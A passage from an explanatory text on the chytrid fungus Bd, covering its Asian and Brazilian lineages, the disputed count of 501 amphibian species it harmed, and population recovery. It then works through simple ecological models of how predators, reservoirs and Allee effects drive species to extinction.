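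The seventh test was to compare Bd's genetic variety across regions, which nobody had yet done. A species usually has the most genetic variety where it has lived longest, because emigrants carry only part of that variety with them.

### A new arrival or an old resident

Berger's team had already asked whether Bd was new to the forests or had long lived there harmlessly. *Distribution and Genetic Diversity of the Amphibian Chytrid in Japan* calls these possibilities the novel pathogen hypothesis and the endemic pathogen hypothesis.

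Genetics can help choose between these explanations. Bd would have built up different mutations in Australia and Panama if it had lived in both for thousands of years, whereas the strains would be nearly identical if it had reached both recently. An early study of 35 strains from North America, Australia, Panama and Africa found little variation, which favoured a recent spread.

*Early-diverging fungal phyla*, a review of fungi that includes the chytrids, reports that later studies complicated this by finding much more variety in Bd, including lineages that lived in particular regions with no apparent effect on their hosts. So Bd had long been present in some places. But outbreaks that wiped out populations happened more often where the hosts had never been exposed to Bd or where a new variant infected them. The review concludes that the evidence favours the spread of new variants over an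 environmental trigger.

### What the genomes showed

O'Hanlon, Rieux and colleagues (2018), in *Recent Asian origin of chytrid fungi causing global amphibian declines*, sequenced the genomes of 177 samples of Bd and combined them with published genomes for a total of 234, from every continent where people had found the fungus. They discovered a new lineage, BdASIA-1, in wild South Korean frogs. Two samples of this lineage differed, on average, at three times as many places in the genome as two samples of any other lineage. Its mix of common and rare variants was also typical of a population that has lived in one region at a steady size for a long time.

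This comparison, which Weldon's team had lacked, suggested that the fungus came from East Asia. But only eight samples represented the Korean lineage, and one of them came from the pet trade in Belgium. Much of Asia remained unsampled, so the fungus may have originated elsewhere in the region.

Most of the die-offs involve a different lineage, which geneticists call the global panzootic lineage, or BdGPL. A panzootic is an animal epidemic that reaches several continents. Earlier estimates of the lineage's age ranged from 100 to 26,000 years. If it were 26,000 years old, it could have spread around the world long before there was any trade to carry it.

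O'Hanlon and colleagues estimated the lineage's age from the rate at which it mutates. Their samples were collected between 1998 and 2016, so the later ones had up to 18 more years to mutate, and their extra mutations gave the rate. The team then used that rate to estimate when the lineage's common ancestor lived. Strains can swap pieces of DNA, which distorts the estimate, so the team used mitochondrial DNA and a stretch of 1.66 million letters of nuclear DNA, both of which are rarely swapped.

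The stretch of nuclear DNA gained about 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ mutations per letter per year, or about 1.2 a year over its whole length. Two strains that separated 50 years ago should therefore differ at about 2 × 1.2 × 50 = 120 places, doubled because both strains have been mutating. The study that gave the figure of 26,000 years had assumed a mutation rate more than 300 times slower.

| Evidence | Estimated date of the common ancestor | 95% range |
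|---|---|---|
| Nuclear DNA | 1898 | 1809–1941 |
| Mitochondrial DNA | 1962 | 1859–1988 |
| Mitochondrial DNA, plus the dates when people first found the lineage in four regions | 1975 | 1939–1989 |

The ranges are wide because the team measured the rate over less than twenty years and projected it back over a century or more, but none comes close to 26,000 years. The ancestor may also have lived in Asia for some time before its descendants left. International trade in amphibians for food, pets and medicine expanded during the twentieth century, so a recent date fits the idea that trade spread the fungus.

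The team also found more direct evidence. Every lineage turned up in traded amphibians, and in ten cases the animals carried a strain that was not native to the area. Wild amphibians on different continents carried closely related strains. Nobody knows how the global lineage first left Asia, and it may not have travelled with frogs shipped on purpose. Asian common toads, for example, recently invaded Madagascar after hiding in mining equipment.

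The global lineage also seems to be unusually dangerous. In a laboratory trial on young common toads, it was more infectious and killed more of them than BdASIA-1, BdCAPE (an African lineage), or a strain from Switzerland. In samples from the wild, the global lineage and BdCAPE both came from diseased animals more often than the Asian and Brazilian lineages did, but the team could not detect a difference between the global lineage and BdCAPE.

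### Infected amphibians from before 1900

Researchers have since found Bd in much older museum specimens. Gómez-Benitez and colleagues cite records from the United States in 1888 and Mexico in 1894. Reptiles Magazine's *Chytrid fungus linked to American bullfrog trade new study says* adds Brazil in 1894 and Japan in 1902, and *Early 1900s Detection of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Korean Amphibians* describes infected specimens from Korea. Southern Africa no longer has the earliest record. The 1888 record also seems to contradict the idea that trade spread the fungus in the twentieth century.

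Both can be true, because the twentieth-century dates apply only to the global lineage. A positive test shows that some kind of Bd was present, and the early American amphibians may have carried an older and milder lineage. They could also have carried an early strain of the global lineage, since the range of the nuclear estimate begins in 1809. Old specimens often have too little fungal DNA left to identify the lineage. The clawed frog of 1938 may not have carried the lineage that later killed frogs in Panama either, because BdCAPE also lives in South Africa.

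### The bullfrog trade and the Brazilian lineage

Recent work has revised part of the Asian account. One lineage of the fungus lives in Brazil's Atlantic Forest, and O'Hanlon's team found a close relative in North American bullfrogs living wild in Korea. They couldn't tell which way the lineage had travelled, so they called it BdASIA-2/BdBRAZIL. In *Origin and global spread of an endemic chytrid fungus lineage* (2025), Ribeiro, Ernetti and colleagues argue that it came from Brazil.

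Agência FAPESP, the news service of a Brazilian research funder, reports that the lineage was in Brazil by 1916, two decades before anyone brought bullfrogs there to farm. At least ten wild Brazilian species carry it, apparently without becoming ill. According to ScienceBlog's *The Frog Farm Pandemic*, the researchers examined 2,280 museum specimens and reconstructed 3,617 trade routes among 48 countries. Outside Brazil, the lineage appears later and almost always in bullfrogs, which tolerate infection well. It was in American markets by 2009 and in South Korea by 2014. Brazil exported bullfrogs to the United States between 1991 and 2009, and the United States sent bullfrogs to South Korea in 2004 and 2008, so trade could have carried the lineage from Brazil to South Korea through the United States.

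This is good evidence about the Brazilian lineage, but it does not show where the global lineage came from. The Wildlife Society's *Lethal frog fungus has origins in Brazil* notes that the two are genetically different. An ancestor of the Brazilian lineage could also have come from Asia long before 1916. Both lineages now live in the Atlantic Forest. *Host Genus and Habitat Use Shape the Distribution of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis Lineages* (Buttimer, Neely and colleagues, 2026) describes the Brazilian lineage as a long-term resident and the global one as an invader.

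Geneticists have also found a fifth lineage. *Hybridization Facilitates Adaptive Evolution in Two Major Fungal Pathogens* describes it as widespread in south-east Asia.

| Lineage | Where people have found it | Effect on amphibians |
|---|---|---|
| Global panzootic lineage (BdGPL) | worldwide | most of the known declines |
| BdCAPE | mainly Africa | less deadly than BdGPL in the toad trial, but common among diseased wild animals |
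| BdASIA-1 | Korea, and the pet trade | no illness in the eight animals sampled |
| BdASIA-2/BdBRAZIL | Brazil, and bullfrogs in the United States and Korea | many Brazilian species seem to tolerate it |
| BdASIA-3 | south-east Asia | probably milder than BdGPL |

### Counting the species

*Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues, 2019) gave the first worldwide count of the species that chytridiomycosis had harmed. It drew on published research, the IUCN Red List (the main international list of threatened species) and the judgement of amphibian specialists around the world.

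The researchers put each species into one of five categories, from a decline of less than 20% to extinction. They attributed a decline to the disease if someone had found wild animals dying of it. Otherwise they looked for signs typical of a Bd epidemic. They relied heavily on this second method because many species had declined before anyone knew about the fungus.

Researchers concluded that chytrid disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, or 6.5% of those described. Ninety were confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* (Bd) was responsible for all the declines except one.

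| Region | Species that declined |
|---|---|
| Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean | 228 |
| South America outside Brazil | 150 |
| Brazil | 50 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 44 |
| Africa | 14 |
| North America outside Mexico | 10 |
| Europe | 5 |
| Asia | 0 |

The absence of declines in Asia is what we would expect if amphibians there have lived with Bd for a very long time. But biologists have monitored amphibians less closely in Asia and Africa, so they may have missed some losses.

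Frogs declined most in places that are wet all year. The worst affected were large species and those that live in or near permanent water. Large frogs take longer to mature, so they replace their losses more slowly. Species with wide ranges declined less severely, perhaps because some of their habitat was unsuitable for the fungus. This difference might be exaggerated, because it is easier to establish that a species has vanished if it lived in only one small area.

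The declines peaked in the 1980s, before the herpetologists met in Canterbury. A smaller peak followed in the early 2000s, when more species declined in western South America. By 2019 new declines had become less common, but 197 of the 501 species (39%) were still declining. Another 60 (12%) showed signs of recovery. Of the rest, 90 were presumed extinct and 119 had no known trend, leaving 35 that seem to have stabilised.

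Most recoveries were small increases in particular populations, and few species were close to their former numbers. Scheele and colleagues estimated that a species that had declined by more than 90%, but was otherwise average, had less than a one in ten chance of recovering.

Later papers sometimes misreport these figures. Gómez-Benitez and colleagues write that Bd drove at least 90 amphibian populations to local extinction. Scheele and colleagues meant 90 species, as *Chytridiomycosis Outbreak in a Chilean Giant Frog (Calyptocephalella gayi) Captive Breeding Program* correctly reports. The difference is large, since the fungus eliminated 30 local populations at El Copé alone. However, "presumed extinct" is less certain than "extinct", and biologists sometimes rediscover a frog species after decades without a sighting.

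### The dispute over the 501

Lambert and 13 co-authors (2020) agreed that the disease had harmed amphibians but challenged the evidence for most of the 501 species. The co-authors included Martha Crump, who had counted the golden toads at Monteverde.

Scheele's team had graded its evidence for each species. For 4.6% of the species, researchers had sampled thoroughly before and after the decline. For 83.8%, the evidence was a correlation, such as other species declining in the same place. For the remaining 11.6%, it was only a specialist's opinion.

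Lambert and colleagues tried to reproduce these grades from the published data. More than half came out differently, and many species dropped from several lines of evidence to expert opinion only. In the table's four evidence columns, 22% of the cells were blank or unclear. For 21 species with supposedly stronger support, the only reference was a survey of expert opinion. The critics also complained that the main text treated all 501 cases as equally well supported and did not discuss other threats, which were often cited as causes in its own sources.

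In *Response to Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity”* (2020), Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues replied that those four columns showed only the most common kinds of evidence. They had based the grades on 454 references and, in some cases, on expert judgement that members of the group had cross-checked. They said the critics' method cast doubt even on some of the best-documented collapses.

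They also defended their use of old papers that suggested other causes. In 1989, for example, a researcher noted that Australia's corroboree frogs had declined during a drought. Bd was not yet known, but later work showed that it had contributed to the decline.

The reply explains why the grades did not match, but an outsider still cannot retrace how the specialists reached them, which was the critics' main complaint. It also overstates the evidence by calling it "unambiguous" for all 501 species, when most of it is correlative. But the fungus may still have harmed species for which the evidence is poor, and the count leaves out species that vanished before anyone named them. The figure of 501 is best treated as an informed estimate that could be too high or too low.

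### Testing one of the old cases

Researchers can check some of these cases with museum specimens. Frogs disappeared from the Boracéia Biological Station, in Brazil's Atlantic Forest, between 1979 and 1982, and some scientists blamed the climate. Ronald Heyer, a Smithsonian curator, had collected frogs there before and after the losses. Penn State's *Ecological cold case* (2026) describes how Jack Boyette and colleagues tested his specimens for Bd.

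ECOticias' *Smithsonian scientists swabbed 327 museum frogs* (2026) reports that none of the 230 frogs collected before the die-off carried the fungus, compared with 57 of the 97 collected afterwards. SciTechDaily's *A 50-Year-Old Mystery* describes the same pattern but gives a larger total of more than 370 specimens, from 17 species. If 2% of the earlier frogs had carried the fungus, and the test never missed an infection, the chance of all 230 testing clean would have been about 1%. The fungus was therefore very rare or absent at Boracéia before the frogs vanished, and common soon afterwards.

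Surprisingly, frogs from the species that had declined most tested negative for Bd. Boyette suggests that these species were so susceptible that infected frogs died before Heyer could collect them. This is plausible because Bd can kill within weeks, but the frogs would also have tested negative if something else had caused the declines. The timing is therefore the main evidence that Bd was responsible at this site.

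The Brazilian lineage had been in Brazil for decades by 1979, so the lineage that newly arrived at Boracéia was more likely the global one, which Buttimer and colleagues link to past declines in the Atlantic Forest.

### Why some populations recover

Boyette's team visited Boracéia six times between 2022 and 2024 and found 12 of the 17 species. Bd was still there, but UA.News' *Frog disappearances in Brazil linked to chytridiomycosis* reports that most populations had recovered. The researchers suggest that the frogs may have become more tolerant over several generations.

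Frogs in Panama seem to have recovered because they changed, rather than because the fungus became milder. In a 2018 study, Voyles and colleagues found that Bd from about a decade after the outbreaks was just as dangerous as Bd from the time of the outbreaks. But skin secretions from frogs that had survived in the wild were better at stopping its growth than secretions from frogs never exposed to it, probably because the more resistant frogs had survived to breed.

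Resistance may depend on when a frog's defences develop. SciTechDaily's *These Toads Are Surviving a Deadly Fungus* (2026) describes research from University College London on antimicrobial peptides, small molecules that amphibians make to kill microbes. Toads in some surviving populations may develop a varied set of these peptides earlier in life. This could be important because Bd often kills young frogs within weeks of their changing from tadpoles.

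Warm places can protect frogs that have no resistance, because the fungus reproduces poorly even at temperatures too low to kill its zoospores. Gómez-Benitez and colleagues report that it releases its first zoospores after two days at 13 to 19°C, but after four to six days at 26 to 27°C. It also produces the fewest zoospores in that warmer range. Survivors from warm sites might later recolonise cooler forest nearby. Scheele and colleagues found that species living at high altitude were less likely to recover. Conditions there suit the fungus, and there are often few neighbouring populations to supply new frogs.

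People can also move resistant frogs to places that have lost theirs. Bd wiped out most populations of the Sierra Nevada yellow-legged frog in California, but a few recovered and became more resistant. In 2024 Roland Knapp and colleagues reported on 15 years of moving frogs from these populations to lakes that had lost their frogs but still had the fungus. Some of the new populations took hold, and the researchers predicted that many had a low risk of dying out within 50 years. This works only for species that still have a recovering population to take frogs from.

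### The salamander fungus and the places still at risk

Bd caused every decline in the 2019 count except that of the fire salamander, a black and yellow species common in much of Europe. A related fungus, *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans*, was killing it. An Martel and colleagues described this fungus in 2013, after fire salamanders in the Netherlands had fallen to about 4% of their former number in a few years. It and Bd are the only chytrids known to infect vertebrates (Wacker, Helmstetter and colleagues, 2024, *Genome variation in the Batrachochytrium pathogens of amphibians*).

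The salamander fungus also comes from Asia, and O'Hanlon and colleagues link its arrival in Europe to the pet trade. It has since spread in northern Europe. Biologists worry most about North America, which has more salamander species than any other continent. In 2020 Hardin Waddle and colleagues reported that tests on about 11,000 wild amphibians in the United States had found no sign of the fungus.

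Few places with many amphibians remain free of Bd, and New Guinea is the most important of them. The island has about 6% of the world's frog species, and Deborah Bower and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had found the fungus there. Many of these frogs live in cool, wet mountains like those where Bd did so much damage in Central America and Australia.

Places that already have one form of Bd are still at risk from others. O'Hanlon and colleagues found three hybrids between lineages, including two in South Africa that combined BdCAPE with the global lineage. Nobody can predict how dangerous a new hybrid will be. In The Scientist's *Origin of frog killing chytrid fungus found*, Lips calls Bd "a whole portfolio of pathogens" and argues that it is still worth stopping the lineages that have not yet spread.

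## Why the last survivors die: models of invasion and extinction

A predator that eats only one kind of prey should starve before it catches the last one, and a disease that needs crowded hosts should die out before it kills them all. This may be part of why Falla expected birds and rats to reach a balance on Big South Cape, and why biologists thought that diseases rarely exterminate their hosts. This reasoning holds when the killer depends on its victim, and a few simple equations show what happens when it does not. The numbers in the examples are illustrative, not measurements.

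### Predators that starve and diseases that fade out

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra published the standard model of a predator and its only prey in the 1920s:

dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = eaNP − mP

Here N is the number of prey and P the number of predators. The prey grow at rate r when there are no predators, and each predator catches a fraction a of the prey per year. Each prey eaten adds e young predators, and predators die at rate m. The right side of the second equation equals P(eaN − m), so predators decline whenever N is below m/(ea). With a = 0.001 a year, e = 0.1 and m = 0.5 a year, they decline when there are fewer than 5,000 prey. As the predators decline, the prey eventually recover.

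The equation for a disease has the same form. If S is the density of susceptible hosts and I the density of infected ones, then

dI/dt = βSI − cI

where β is the transmission rate and c is the removal rate, at which infected hosts die or recover. Infections decline when S is below c/β, which is the threshold host density. Suppose that frogs stay infectious for 20 days on average, so c is 0.05 a day, and that β is 0.0005 a day for each frog per hectare. The threshold is then 0.05/0.0005 = 100 frogs per hectare. In a forest with 400 frogs per hectare, R0 is βS/c = 4.

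The epidemic continues after the density falls to 100, because the many frogs already infected keep infecting others. If every infected frog dies and none are born in the meantime, the fraction s that escapes infection satisfies s = e^(−R0(1 − s)). For an R0 of 4, s is about 2%, or eight frogs per hectare. A valley that started with 10,000 frogs would still have about 200.

In the simplest models, a parasite that infects only one species always dies out before its host, according to De Castro and Bolker's *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction* (2005). The historical record seems consistent with this. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, an article about a cancer of Tasmanian devils, reports no known case of a single-species disease driving its host entirely to extinction.

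### Rats with other food

Rats on an island eat mostly plants, so they don't starve when the birds become scarce. If other food keeps them at a steady density P, the second equation no longer matters and the first becomes

dN/dt = rN − aPN = (r − aP)N

The birds die out whenever aP is greater than r. Suppose an island has 10,000 pairs of a slow-breeding seabird with r = 0.05 a year, and rats kill them at a rate aP of 0.35 a year. The population then shrinks at 0.30 a year, so it halves every 2.3 years and falls to one pair after ln(10,000)/0.30, or about 31 years.

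A large population gives little protection in this model. With 100,000 pairs, the last pair would be reached less than eight years later. That pair faces the same yearly risk as any pair did at the start, because just as many rats are looking for it.

The birds may have fed some of the rats, in which case rat numbers will fall a little as the birds disappear. But if the island's other food can support enough rats to keep aP greater than r, the birds can't recover when they become rare.

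Some island animals survive beside rats, and the equation allows for several possible reasons. The animals may breed fast enough to replace their losses, which means a higher r. Cracks in rock may put some of them out of reach, which lowers a. Rats may also learn to look for common food and ignore rare prey, in which case a falls as the prey become scarce, and the last survivors escape even though the rats aren't starving.

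### Handling time and the strong Allee effect

The equation above has each rat eating twice as many birds when there are twice as many to eat. A real rat needs time to kill and eat each one. If this handling time is h, the equation becomes

dN/dt = rN − aPN/(1 + ahN)

In a big colony, the rats spend most of their hunting time eating, so each bird is safer. In a small colony they have time to look for more. The birds' losses balance their growth at

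N* = (aP/r − 1)/(ah)

With the same r and aP as before, and ah = 0.001, N* is (7 − 1)/0.001 = 6,000 pairs. A colony of 10,000 pairs therefore survives a density of rats that destroys a colony of 5,000.

| Pairs in the colony | Loss rate to rats, per year | Net growth rate, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.032 | +0.018 |
| 6,000 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.058 | −0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.175 | −0.125 |
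| 100 | 0.318 | −0.268 |

This is an example of a strong Allee effect, named after the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee, in which a population shrinks if it is below a certain size and grows if it is above it. Predation is one cause. Small populations may also shrink because animals fail to find mates or are too few to defend themselves as a group.

The decline is hard to notice at first. The colony of 5,000 pairs takes about 17 years to lose its first thousand and about 43 years to fall to 1,000. Only one pair is left 27 years after that. Someone who counted the colony for the first few years would probably blame the small losses on bad weather.

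Rats can also leave a colony vulnerable to extinction even if it has lived beside them for centuries. A visitor to such a colony, with 10,000 pairs, might reasonably conclude that the rats did no serious harm. But if a storm or a few years of hunting cut it to 5,000, the rats would wipe out the rest. People would probably blame the storm or the hunting, although a colony without rats would have recovered.

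### Reservoir hosts and spores

A reservoir host does for a disease what other food does for rats. Suppose that a tolerant species in the same stream exposes each susceptible frog to infection at a constant rate φ, and that infected frogs die without breeding. When susceptible frogs are rare, they seldom infect each other, and their numbers follow

dS/dt = (r − φ)S

This is the rat equation with φ in place of aP. The frogs die out if φ is greater than r, because there is no threshold host density below which the disease fades out and spares the last of them. De Castro and Bolker compared the theory with field studies and found that the two factors the studies most often cited in extinctions caused by disease were a reservoir and a population that was small before the epidemic.

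The reservoir can also be a place. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) describes a fungus that attacks hibernating bats and can survive in their caves without them, so its spread doesn't depend strongly on how many bats there are. Since 2006 it has wiped out local populations of several North American bat species.

Bd can persist in water, in tolerant frogs and in tadpoles. Louca, Lampo and Doebeli (2014), in *Assessing host extinction risk following exposure to Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, modeled a single frog species to see which factors mattered most. They simulated a healthy population, usually for ten years, and introduced the fungus in the second year. They ran the model thousands of times, varying the frogs' breeding, the spread of the fungus and other factors. Extinction became almost certain once the water's supply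 of zoospores from sources other than the infected frogs passed a certain level.

Without an outside supply of zoospores, the model's results depended most on how readily adult frogs picked up zoospores and how long zoospores survived in the water. Infection usually slows as frogs die, but long-lived zoospores delay this slowdown because the water stays infectious after most of the frogs that produced them have died. Researchers still disagreed about whether infectious zoospores live that long in nature.

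The model also gives a threshold. For frogs with only one life stage, the number of new zoospores that each free zoospore eventually gives rise to in the water is

Q0 = ηβN / (μ(R − λ))

where N is the number of frogs, β the rate at which a frog picks up zoospores, η the rate at which infections release new ones, and μ the rate at which free zoospores disappear. R is the rate at which new frogs replace old ones, and λ is the rate at which an infection grows on a frog without further zoospores from other frogs. The fungus invades if Q0 is above 1, so the smallest number of frogs that can support it is μ(R − λ)/(ηβ). As λ approaches R, this number falls to zero. An infection that grows quickly enough on each frog can invade however few frogs there are.

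In the simulations, tadpoles that tolerated infection kept the fungus going, but they also grew up to replace adults that had died. With no outside supply of zoospores, 21% of the simulated populations died out when tadpoles tolerated infection and 25% when they suffered from it. These percentages depend on the range of values the researchers tried, so they are not estimates for real frogs.

A predator or parasite is likely to drive a species extinct when it can survive on something else and is common enough to kill members of that species faster than they can breed. Examples include rats that live on seeds, snakes on Guam that live on lizards, and malaria parasites in Hawaii that live in resistant birds.

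### When a killer has only one victim

The condition has exceptions, because a killer that depends on one victim species can sometimes exterminate it too. A sexually transmitted disease is the clearest example. Animals look for mates even when they are few, so an infected animal may infect as many others in a sparse population as in a dense one. R0 then stays the same as the population shrinks, and there is no threshold host density.

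Tasmanian devils have a contagious cancer that they pass on by biting, often during mating. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* explains that the cancer probably has no reservoir, but could in theory still kill all the devils if its spread depends on the proportion of infected devils and not on their density. Devils have declined by up to 90% in some places but have not died out.

A small population can also die out by chance. Suppose that each animal reproduces at a rate of 0.55 a year and dies at a rate of 0.50, so r is 0.05 and the population should grow. If births and deaths are independent from one animal to another, a population of N animals eventually dies out with probability (0.50/0.55)^N. That is about 39% for ten animals, but less than one in 10,000 for a hundred. This also helps to explain why so many introductions fail, since a few newly arrived rats can die out by chance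 too.

An epidemic can cause an extinction without killing every animal. Deredec and Courchamp point out that several processes, including the Allee effect, put small populations at risk whether or not they have parasites. If frogs need at least ten per hectare to find mates, an epidemic that leaves eight dooms them, even if the disease then disappears.

What kills the last members of a species may also have little to do with what caused its decline. McCallum and colleagues describe a Polynesian land snail, *Partula turgida*, whose last known members died of a microsporidian infection in London Zoo. The snail had already disappeared from the wild for other reasons. Its extinction is one of the very few that biologists can attribute to an infection with certainty. McCallum (2012) notes in *Disease and the dynamics of extinction* that firm evidence of this kind is hard to gather after an extinction.

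### Infection load in Californian frogs

The simple disease model counts each animal as either infected or not. It leaves out infection load, the amount of a parasite that one host carries. Load matters for Bd because the fungus keeps multiplying on a frog and kills it only when there is enough of it.

Vredenburg, Knapp and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamics of an emerging disease drive large-scale amphibian population extinctions*, followed the chytrid fungus as it reached yellow-legged frogs in three lake basins in California's Sierra Nevada. Soon after it arrived in a population, nearly all the frogs carried it, and their fungal loads rose together. Mass deaths began only when the load reached about 10,000 zoospores, as measured by DNA on a skin swab. By then almost every surviving frog was already infected, so the fall in numbers came too late to slow the disease.

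*Mitigating amphibian disease* writes out the growth of an infection on one frog in a way that makes this easier to see. With L for the load, its equation is

dL/dt = b + gL

where b is the rate at which new infections arrive from the water. The rate g is the infection's own growth on the frog, which is positive if the fungus reinfects its host faster than the frog sheds it. Suppose that b is 10 a day, g is 0.1 a day, and a frog dies at a load of 10,000. A clean frog placed in the water dies after 46 days. If someone moves it to clean water after ten days, it has a load of only about 170, but it still dies on day 51. Removing every other frog from the lake would have gained it five days.

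If g is −0.1 instead, the load levels off at b/0.1 = 100 and the frog lives. The number of zoospores in the water then matters much more, because the infection can't sustain itself on the frog.

Briggs, Knapp and Vredenburg (2010), in *Enzootic and epizootic dynamics of the chytrid fungal pathogen of amphibians*, studied populations of the same frogs that had declined but survived. Over five years, infected adults carried low levels of the fungus, often lost it and caught it again, and usually lived from one year to the next. In the researchers' model, the same frogs and fungus could produce either result. A dense population filled the water with zoospores and collapsed, while a sparse one could persist with light infections. The model can explain survival without more resistant frogs or a milder fungus, although it doesn't rule out either.

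*Pathogen invasion history elucidates contemporary host pathogen dynamics* reports that 60 to 75% of frogs around Yosemite were infected, with less than one zoospore's worth of DNA on a swab. In the collapsing populations further south, all the frogs were infected and their loads exceeded 10,000. A survey that recorded only whether frogs were infected would have missed much of the difference between the two areas.

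The frogs also died too quickly to replace their losses. According to *Using stochastic epidemiological models to evaluate conservation strategies for endangered amphibians*, all the adults in a Sierra Nevada population can die within one to three months, while young frogs take several years to mature. These frogs are often the only amphibians in their lake, so a population can collapse without a second amphibian species present.

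Where another species is present, it can sustain the fungus. *A Reservoir Species for the Emerging Amphibian Pathogen Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* compares yellow-legged frogs with Pacific chorus frogs in one Californian basin. Between 2003 and 2010, as the fungus spread, yellow-legged frogs disappeared from 22 of their 31 lakes and ponds. The chorus frogs remained in all 26 of theirs and colonised another. Eight of 12 chorus frogs tested in 2009 carried the fungus, and in the laboratory several had persistent loads that would have killed a yellow-legged frog. The field sample was small, but chorus frogs can clearly survive heavy infections.

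Very susceptible frogs may make an outbreak worse for other species before they disappear. In *Fungal Infection Intensity and Zoospore Output of Atelopus zeteki* (2014), DiRenzo, Langhammer and colleagues infected eight Panamanian golden frogs with chytrid fungus. The frogs' fungal loads grew exponentially to several orders of magnitude above those reported for most other species. A few such frogs could release a great many infectious zoospores into a shared stream.

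Fungal load seems to matter elsewhere too. *Early maturation of host antimicrobial peptide defences is associated with host–pathogen coexistence* studied young midwife toads at four lakes in the Pyrenees. At the lake where the epidemic continued, 17 of 26 toads were dead, compared with 10 of 130 at the three lakes where toads coexisted with the fungus. Infected toads at the epidemic lake also had much higher loads, although only five infected toads from that lake were available for the comparison.

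Hollanders, Grogan and colleagues (2022), in *Recovered frog populations coexist with endemic Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis despite load‐dependent mortality*, found that heavier chytrid infections still killed Australian rainforest frogs in populations that had recovered. The populations survive because enough new frogs replace the dead. Similarly, in a model of a Venezuelan harlequin toad in *Living with the pathogenic chytrid fungus*, whether the toads died out depended more on how many young toads joined the population and how long the fungus's zoospores lasted in the water than on how deadly the infection was.

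### Evolving in time

A population can also survive if resistant animals breed quickly enough to replace the rest. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue. In *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, Balstad and Baskett (2026) simulated populations in which one gene could protect against a new disease, and ran each combination of conditions 2,500 times. They represented a reservoir as a constant extra chance of infection, like φ above.

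Extinction was generally more likely with a reservoir, because the disease kept coming back and the population could recover only by evolving. Without a reservoir, the disease often disappeared after the population fell, and the population then recovered without evolving. Recovery through evolution was more likely in large populations, which have more mutations to draw on, and when the protective gene helped infected animals survive instead of preventing infection. The gene also had to give strong protection without reducing the number of young too much.

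A protective gene could even do slight harm in populations without a reservoir. If the gene lowered its carriers' fitness in other ways and only kept infected animals alive, the disease persisted, so the population stayed small for longer and its risk of extinction rose a little. The model did not let the disease evolve to overcome the new defence. Real resistance may also depend on many genes, which would probably make rescue less likely.

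### Rabbits, cats and rats

An introduced prey species can sustain a predator that also kills native animals. Cats on a remote island may go hungry when the seabirds leave after breeding. If people also bring rabbits, the cats can eat all year, and the seabirds return to find many more of them. The rabbits survive because they breed quickly and have always lived with predators. Biologists call the increased predation on native animals hyperpredation. In 2001 Gary Roemer and colleagues described a case on California's Channel Islands, where feral pigs provided enough food for golden eagles to settle, and the eagles then killed most of the native foxes.

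Bate and Hilker (2012), in *Rabbits protecting birds*, show that hyperpredation may be weak or absent. Rabbits increase the number of cats, but they also take up some of the cats' hunting time. Suppose an island without rabbits supports 10 cats. If rabbits raise this to 100 and each cat spends three-quarters of its hunting time on rabbits, the birds face the equivalent of 25 full-time cats and are worse off. If the number of cats rises only to 30, the birds face the equivalent of 7.5 and are better off.

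Cats eat rats as well as birds. Courchamp, Langlais and Sugihara (1999), in *Cats protecting birds*, modelled an island with all three and found that removing the cats could lead to the birds' extinction. Ecologists call it mesopredator release when the removal of a top predator lets a smaller predator multiply. Suppose the birds' growth rate without predators, r, is 0.15 a year, and they lose 0.10 to cats and 0.02 to rats. They then grow at 0.03 a year. If people remove the cats and the rats multiply until they kill birds at 0.20 a year, the birds decline at 0.05 a year.

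In *Cats protecting birds revisited*, Fan, Kuang and Feng (2005) rebuilt the model because they saw problems in how it represented hunting. Their version describes how predators divide their time between kinds of prey, and they used it to look for ways to save the birds by controlling cats or rats.

Some field evidence also comes from 25 years of records of Cook's petrel, a small seabird, on Little Barrier Island in New Zealand, which Matt Rayner and colleagues reported in 2007. The petrels raised fewer chicks after people removed the cats, and did better after people removed the Pacific rats too. Cats can help seabirds only by holding back rats, so they bring no benefit on an island without rats. Where both are present, the model supports removing both.

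### How fast an invader spreads

A species that lives in several places can survive the loss of one of them, at least until the invader reaches the others. The simplest estimate of an invader's speed is

v = 2√(rD)

Ronald Fisher derived this formula in 1937 for a gene spreading through a population, and ecologists later applied it to animals. The invader's growth rate when it is rare is r, and D measures how far individuals wander. On flat, uniform land, their average squared distance from where they started is 4Dt after time t. If animals typically end up 1 kilometre away after a year, D is 0.25 square kilometres a year. With an r of 1 a year, the front advances at 2 × √(1 × 0.25) = 1 kilometre a year. Because of the square root, an invader that grows four times as fast spreads only twice as fast.

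Vredenburg and colleagues found that Bd spread between neighbouring frog populations in California at roughly 700 metres a year. The epidemic that Laurance's team inferred in Queensland would have covered 100 kilometres a year or more. The formula can give both speeds only if rD was about 20,000 times as large in Queensland as in California. It is much more likely that something carried the fungus over long distances in Queensland.

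The formula fails in such cases because it assumes that organisms spread by many short movements. If a few travel very far, they start new populations ahead of the front, and the invasion can speed up instead of settling at a constant rate. A single r and D also can't describe spread across a continent where habitat varies, which may be one reason house sparrows spread so unevenly across Australia.

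A strong Allee effect, by contrast, makes an invasion slower than the formula predicts, because the first few animals to arrive in a new place may die out before others join them. In a standard model, the front stops if the threshold below which a population shrinks is half the number the habitat can support, and retreats if the threshold is higher. Ships can carry a population past this threshold by landing many animals in one place, or a few at a time repeatedly.

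## How often an introduction ends in extinction: counts and disputes since 1996

The models show how an introduced species can wipe out a native one, but not how often this happens. The share of extinctions that involve introduced species is easy to confuse with the share of introductions that lead to an extinction. Suppose people introduce 10,000 species, ten native species die out, and introduced species helped to kill six of the ten. Introduced species then contributed to 60% of the extinctions, but there was fewer than one such extinction per thousand introductions.

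### The share of extinctions

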